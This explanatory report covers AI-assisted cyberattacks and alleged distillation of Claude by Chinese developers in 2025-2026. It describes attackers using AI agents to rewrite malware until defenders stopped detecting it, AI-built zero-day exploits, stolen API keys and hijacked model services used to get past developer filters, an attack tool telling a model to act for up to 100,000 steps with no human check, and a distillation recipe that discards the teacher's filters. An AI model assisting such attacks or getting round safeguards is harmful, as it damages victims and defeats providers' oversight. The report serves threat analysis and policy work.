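*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that independent analysts found the group's tools unsophisticated and thought the new part was the coordination and volume of work. A state could presumably have paid for something better, but this one managed with a commercial model and free tools.

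### Attacks in 2026

OpenAI (2025) wrote in October that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining "novel offensive capability" from its models. That may have been accurate then, but cases from the following months make it look outdated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security software had begun to recognise its malware, and if so, rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. Attackers normally have to spend time building new tools once defenders learn to recognise the old ones, and this group had automated much of that work.

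Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another break-in, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

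Most of these attackers got in through familiar weaknesses that many organisations have, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Cheap AI labour should therefore lead to more attacks even if the methods stay the same.

The hacktivist and another criminal used free agent programs such as PentAGI. Anthropic says these programs reproduce much of the framework from the 2025 espionage campaign, so the attackers didn't need a leaked harness.

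Anthropic's review of a larger sample, 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, gives some idea of more routine misuse. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic concluded that skill at coordinating AI, rather than technical skill, now separated the high-risk users from the rest.

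### Previously unknown exploits built with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular free tool for managing computers over the web. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group had planned to use the exploit on many victims, but mistakes probably interfered with the plan. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which fixed it.

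Google had high confidence in its conclusion, but inferred it from the finished code. It thinks Claude Mythos was probably not involved, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. That doesn't establish which model the criminals used or how they got access to it.

The French-speaking hacktivist's case is better evidence because Anthropic had records of the work itself. In spring 2026, the hacktivist used Claude to write and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites. The exploit, which needed no valid password, gave the hacktivist an administrator account and worked on at least four victims' sites.

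Anthropic also found a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran vulnerability research around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own lab. A separate effort aimed at network appliances produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though many flaws that AI agents report turn out to be false. The group worked from the finished software. State hackers stole source code for a similar kind of product from F5 in 2025, but this group apparently got useful results without it.

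The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* reports that state-backed hackers from China, North Korea and Russia have also used AI for vulnerability research, and that some malware now sends requests to Google's Gemini model while it runs. Such malware depends on a hosted service, so Google can in principle cut off its access.

### Stolen keys and hijacked services

An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends to an AI service to identify which account to bill. Companies sometimes leave keys in public code or apps by accident, and criminals collect and sell them. An attacker with a stolen key can run a model at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

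Several of the 2026 attackers relied on such keys. The hacktivist's month-long campaign relied entirely on them. ShinyHunters affiliates took one from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the keys came from its customers' systems and that nobody broke into its own systems.

An attacker with a stolen key doesn't pay for output, so they may as well use the best model the key can reach. Attackers who pay have a reason to choose a cheaper model. Fortune (2026) gives prices per million output tokens of $50 for Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, so the same money buys about 57 times as much output from DeepSeek as from Fable. The developer's filters still apply to an attacker using a stolen key, which may be why Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable.

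Criminals trade in this access. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access that actually ran on a different model, and stole its customers' real Claude logins to sell to other resellers. A Russian-speaking extortionist stole keys from an AI vendor's test system, then used similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt failed, whereas the Discord group got into Mythos Preview with a contractor's login.

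Some attackers use AI services that their owners have left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy of such a service, set up by the security company Symantec. That summer, the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. They wanted the model to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human.

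The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys. These requests show strong interest in free access. But Symantec caught the instructions before any model had acted on them, so they don't show how well the tool works. An attacker who hijacks whatever service is open also has to use whatever model it runs, which is fine for cryptocurrency mining but probably not for building browser exploits.

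The table gives each attacker's known access to AI.

| Attacker | Source | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Anthropic | Hosted accounts |
| Russian espionage operation | Anthropic | Hosted Claude; unclear how they got access |
| Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates | Anthropic | Hosted accounts |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Anthropic | Hosted accounts and stolen keys |
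| Russian-speaking extortionist | Anthropic | Own keys, then stolen ones |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | Stolen keys |
| Criminals with the two-factor exploit | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unknown |
| Operators of the tool Symantec caught | Markovic | Exposed services, possibly including open-weight models |

### How distillation works

To distil a stronger "teacher" model into a "student", a developer needs a working student to start from and then takes five steps:

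1. Collect a large number of tasks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
3. Discard bad answers, for instance by running the code or having a model grade it.
4. Fine-tune the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
5. Test the student and collect more answers where it is weak.

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token of the teacher's answer from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

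*Loss = average of −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)*

If the student gave the right token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.3 to the sum, but it adds only 0.22 if training raises the chance to 80%. After millions of these adjustments, the student tends to answer as the teacher would. It doesn't inherit the teacher's filters, and it learns to refuse only if the saved answers include refusals.

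Distillation is normal practice in the industry. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to make them faster and cheaper, and that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. The dispute is about companies that secretly distil another company's model in breach of its terms of service.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

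Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. The clearest sign was tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts. Anthropic also matched some account details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

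In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much higher.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
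| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |

Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase is extra traffic and how much is better detection, because only Anthropic has the records. Not all of the exchanges served as training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they had come from Kimi. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

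The US government joined the accusations on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, blamed mainly China-based actors in a memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. The two models came out so close together that researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot would have had time to distil Fable.

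In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a more detailed accusation against six companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that Moonshot had distilled 18 US models, including Fable 5. Anthropic's report supports the general charge of distillation better than the claim about Fable. It says Moonshot sent the vast majority of those forwarded requests to Opus models, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Z.ai.

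The Chinese government has rejected the accusations on the companies' behalf. Its embassy in Washington issued a denial first, according to TechRadar. The Ministry of Commerce then said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. The second point is at least partly true, since Fortune reports that the US company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

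Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of Claude's answers for distillation. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers more independent than Tian also complained about the lack of evidence against Moonshot, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

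Large-scale distillation of Claude probably happened, given how specific Anthropic's account is. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

### Does hacking ability carry over?

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from Claude could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but completed no browser exploits, since Anthropic's filters would have blocked the answers it needed. This explanation only works if Moonshot relied heavily on Claude. Moonshot also says it removed hacking data from Kimi's training, which could explain the same result. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also completed no exploits.

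However, Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help produce dangerous abilities, including hacking, even when the saved exchanges contain little about hacking. The idea is that distillation improves general reasoning, which helps with almost every task. Anthropic doesn't say how large the effect is.

Both could be right. Attacking a network takes mostly ordinary technical knowledge, so general skill should help a lot. A browser exploit takes more specialised knowledge, which a student is less likely to pick up from answers about everyday programming.

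Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may be an example of distillation aimed specifically at hacking. According to Anthropic, before releasing the model, Z.ai turned public vulnerability records into hacking exercises and collected solutions from another US developer's best model. Z.ai had tried Fable first but gave up because the filters spoiled the results. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and could build complete exploits.

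The timing is consistent with hacking ability carrying over when the answers are about hacking. But Z.ai could have made much of the same progress by training on the exercises directly, and the account comes from a competitor. If the account is right, filters on a commercial model stop misuse by its own users and also keep exploit techniques out of other companies' models. One developer with weak filters could undo much of that benefit.

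Most attackers have no reason to distil a closed model themselves, because they can download the finished model if a developer like Z.ai publishes it. The 16 million answers alleged in February would have cost $800,000 at Fable's price if each had been 1,000 tokens long. The length is a guess and older models had other prices, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower. Stolen API keys would reduce the bill, but the attacker would still have to train the student model and avoid getting caught.

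### How much does AI access help people?

The threat reports give only a rough idea of how much AI helped these attackers. Anthropic judges uplift by how much AI added to an attack's speed, scale and depth, compared with the same attack without AI. Nobody can rerun a real campaign without Claude to check, so these assessments remain the company's opinion.

The trial by Yu and colleagues compared 20 testers with AI to 20 without. In the AI group, 65% had findings on internal machines, compared with 15% in the other group. A gap this large would arise by chance in only about 3 of 1,000 such trials. But because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 24 to 76 percentage points.

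The participants were also penetration testers, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps a novice. It doesn't show whether an attacker would do better with a filtered commercial model or a free unfiltered one, either. A trial would need about 370 participants per group to distinguish a 65% success rate with one from a 55% rate with the other.

### What the public record misses

An attacker who runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers leaves no record with any AI company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers ran 100 campaigns on commercial services and 100 on downloaded models. If investigators identified the AI in 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public would hear about 20 commercial cases and one involving a downloaded model. Downloaded models would then seem to account for about 5% of these campaigns, although attackers used them in half.

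Each developer also sees only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, so a ban by one company may not end a campaign. Companies also publish their most interesting cases. Anthropic says its September examples are not typical, so they are a poor guide to how often attackers do what the examples show they can do.

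Victims can supply only some of the missing information. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the models of early 2026 were noisy and fairly easy to detect when they attacked a network. But a victim who notices an intruder usually can't tell which model was involved.

The costs below come from different sources and are not directly comparable. The entries for skill and detection are judgements based on the cases above.

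| Route | Cost to the attacker | Delay | Skill needed | Risk of detection | Evidence that attackers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | About £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company network | Minutes | Low | High, since the developer sees every request | Strong |
| Stolen key | Little, as the owner pays | Time to find or buy a key | Low to buy, moderate to steal | Moderate, since the requests look like the owner's | Strong |
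| Hijacked service | Little, as the owner pays | Time to find an open service | Moderate | Low until the owner notices | Moderate |
| Downloaded model | About $42 per successful attack on a simulated network | Four to seven months behind the best closed models | Moderate | Very low with the AI developer, unchanged with the victim | Weak, though tests show the ability |
| Distilling a closed model | Perhaps $800,000 for the answers, plus training | Probably weeks or months | High | High, because of the volume | Fairly strong for AI companies, none for criminals |
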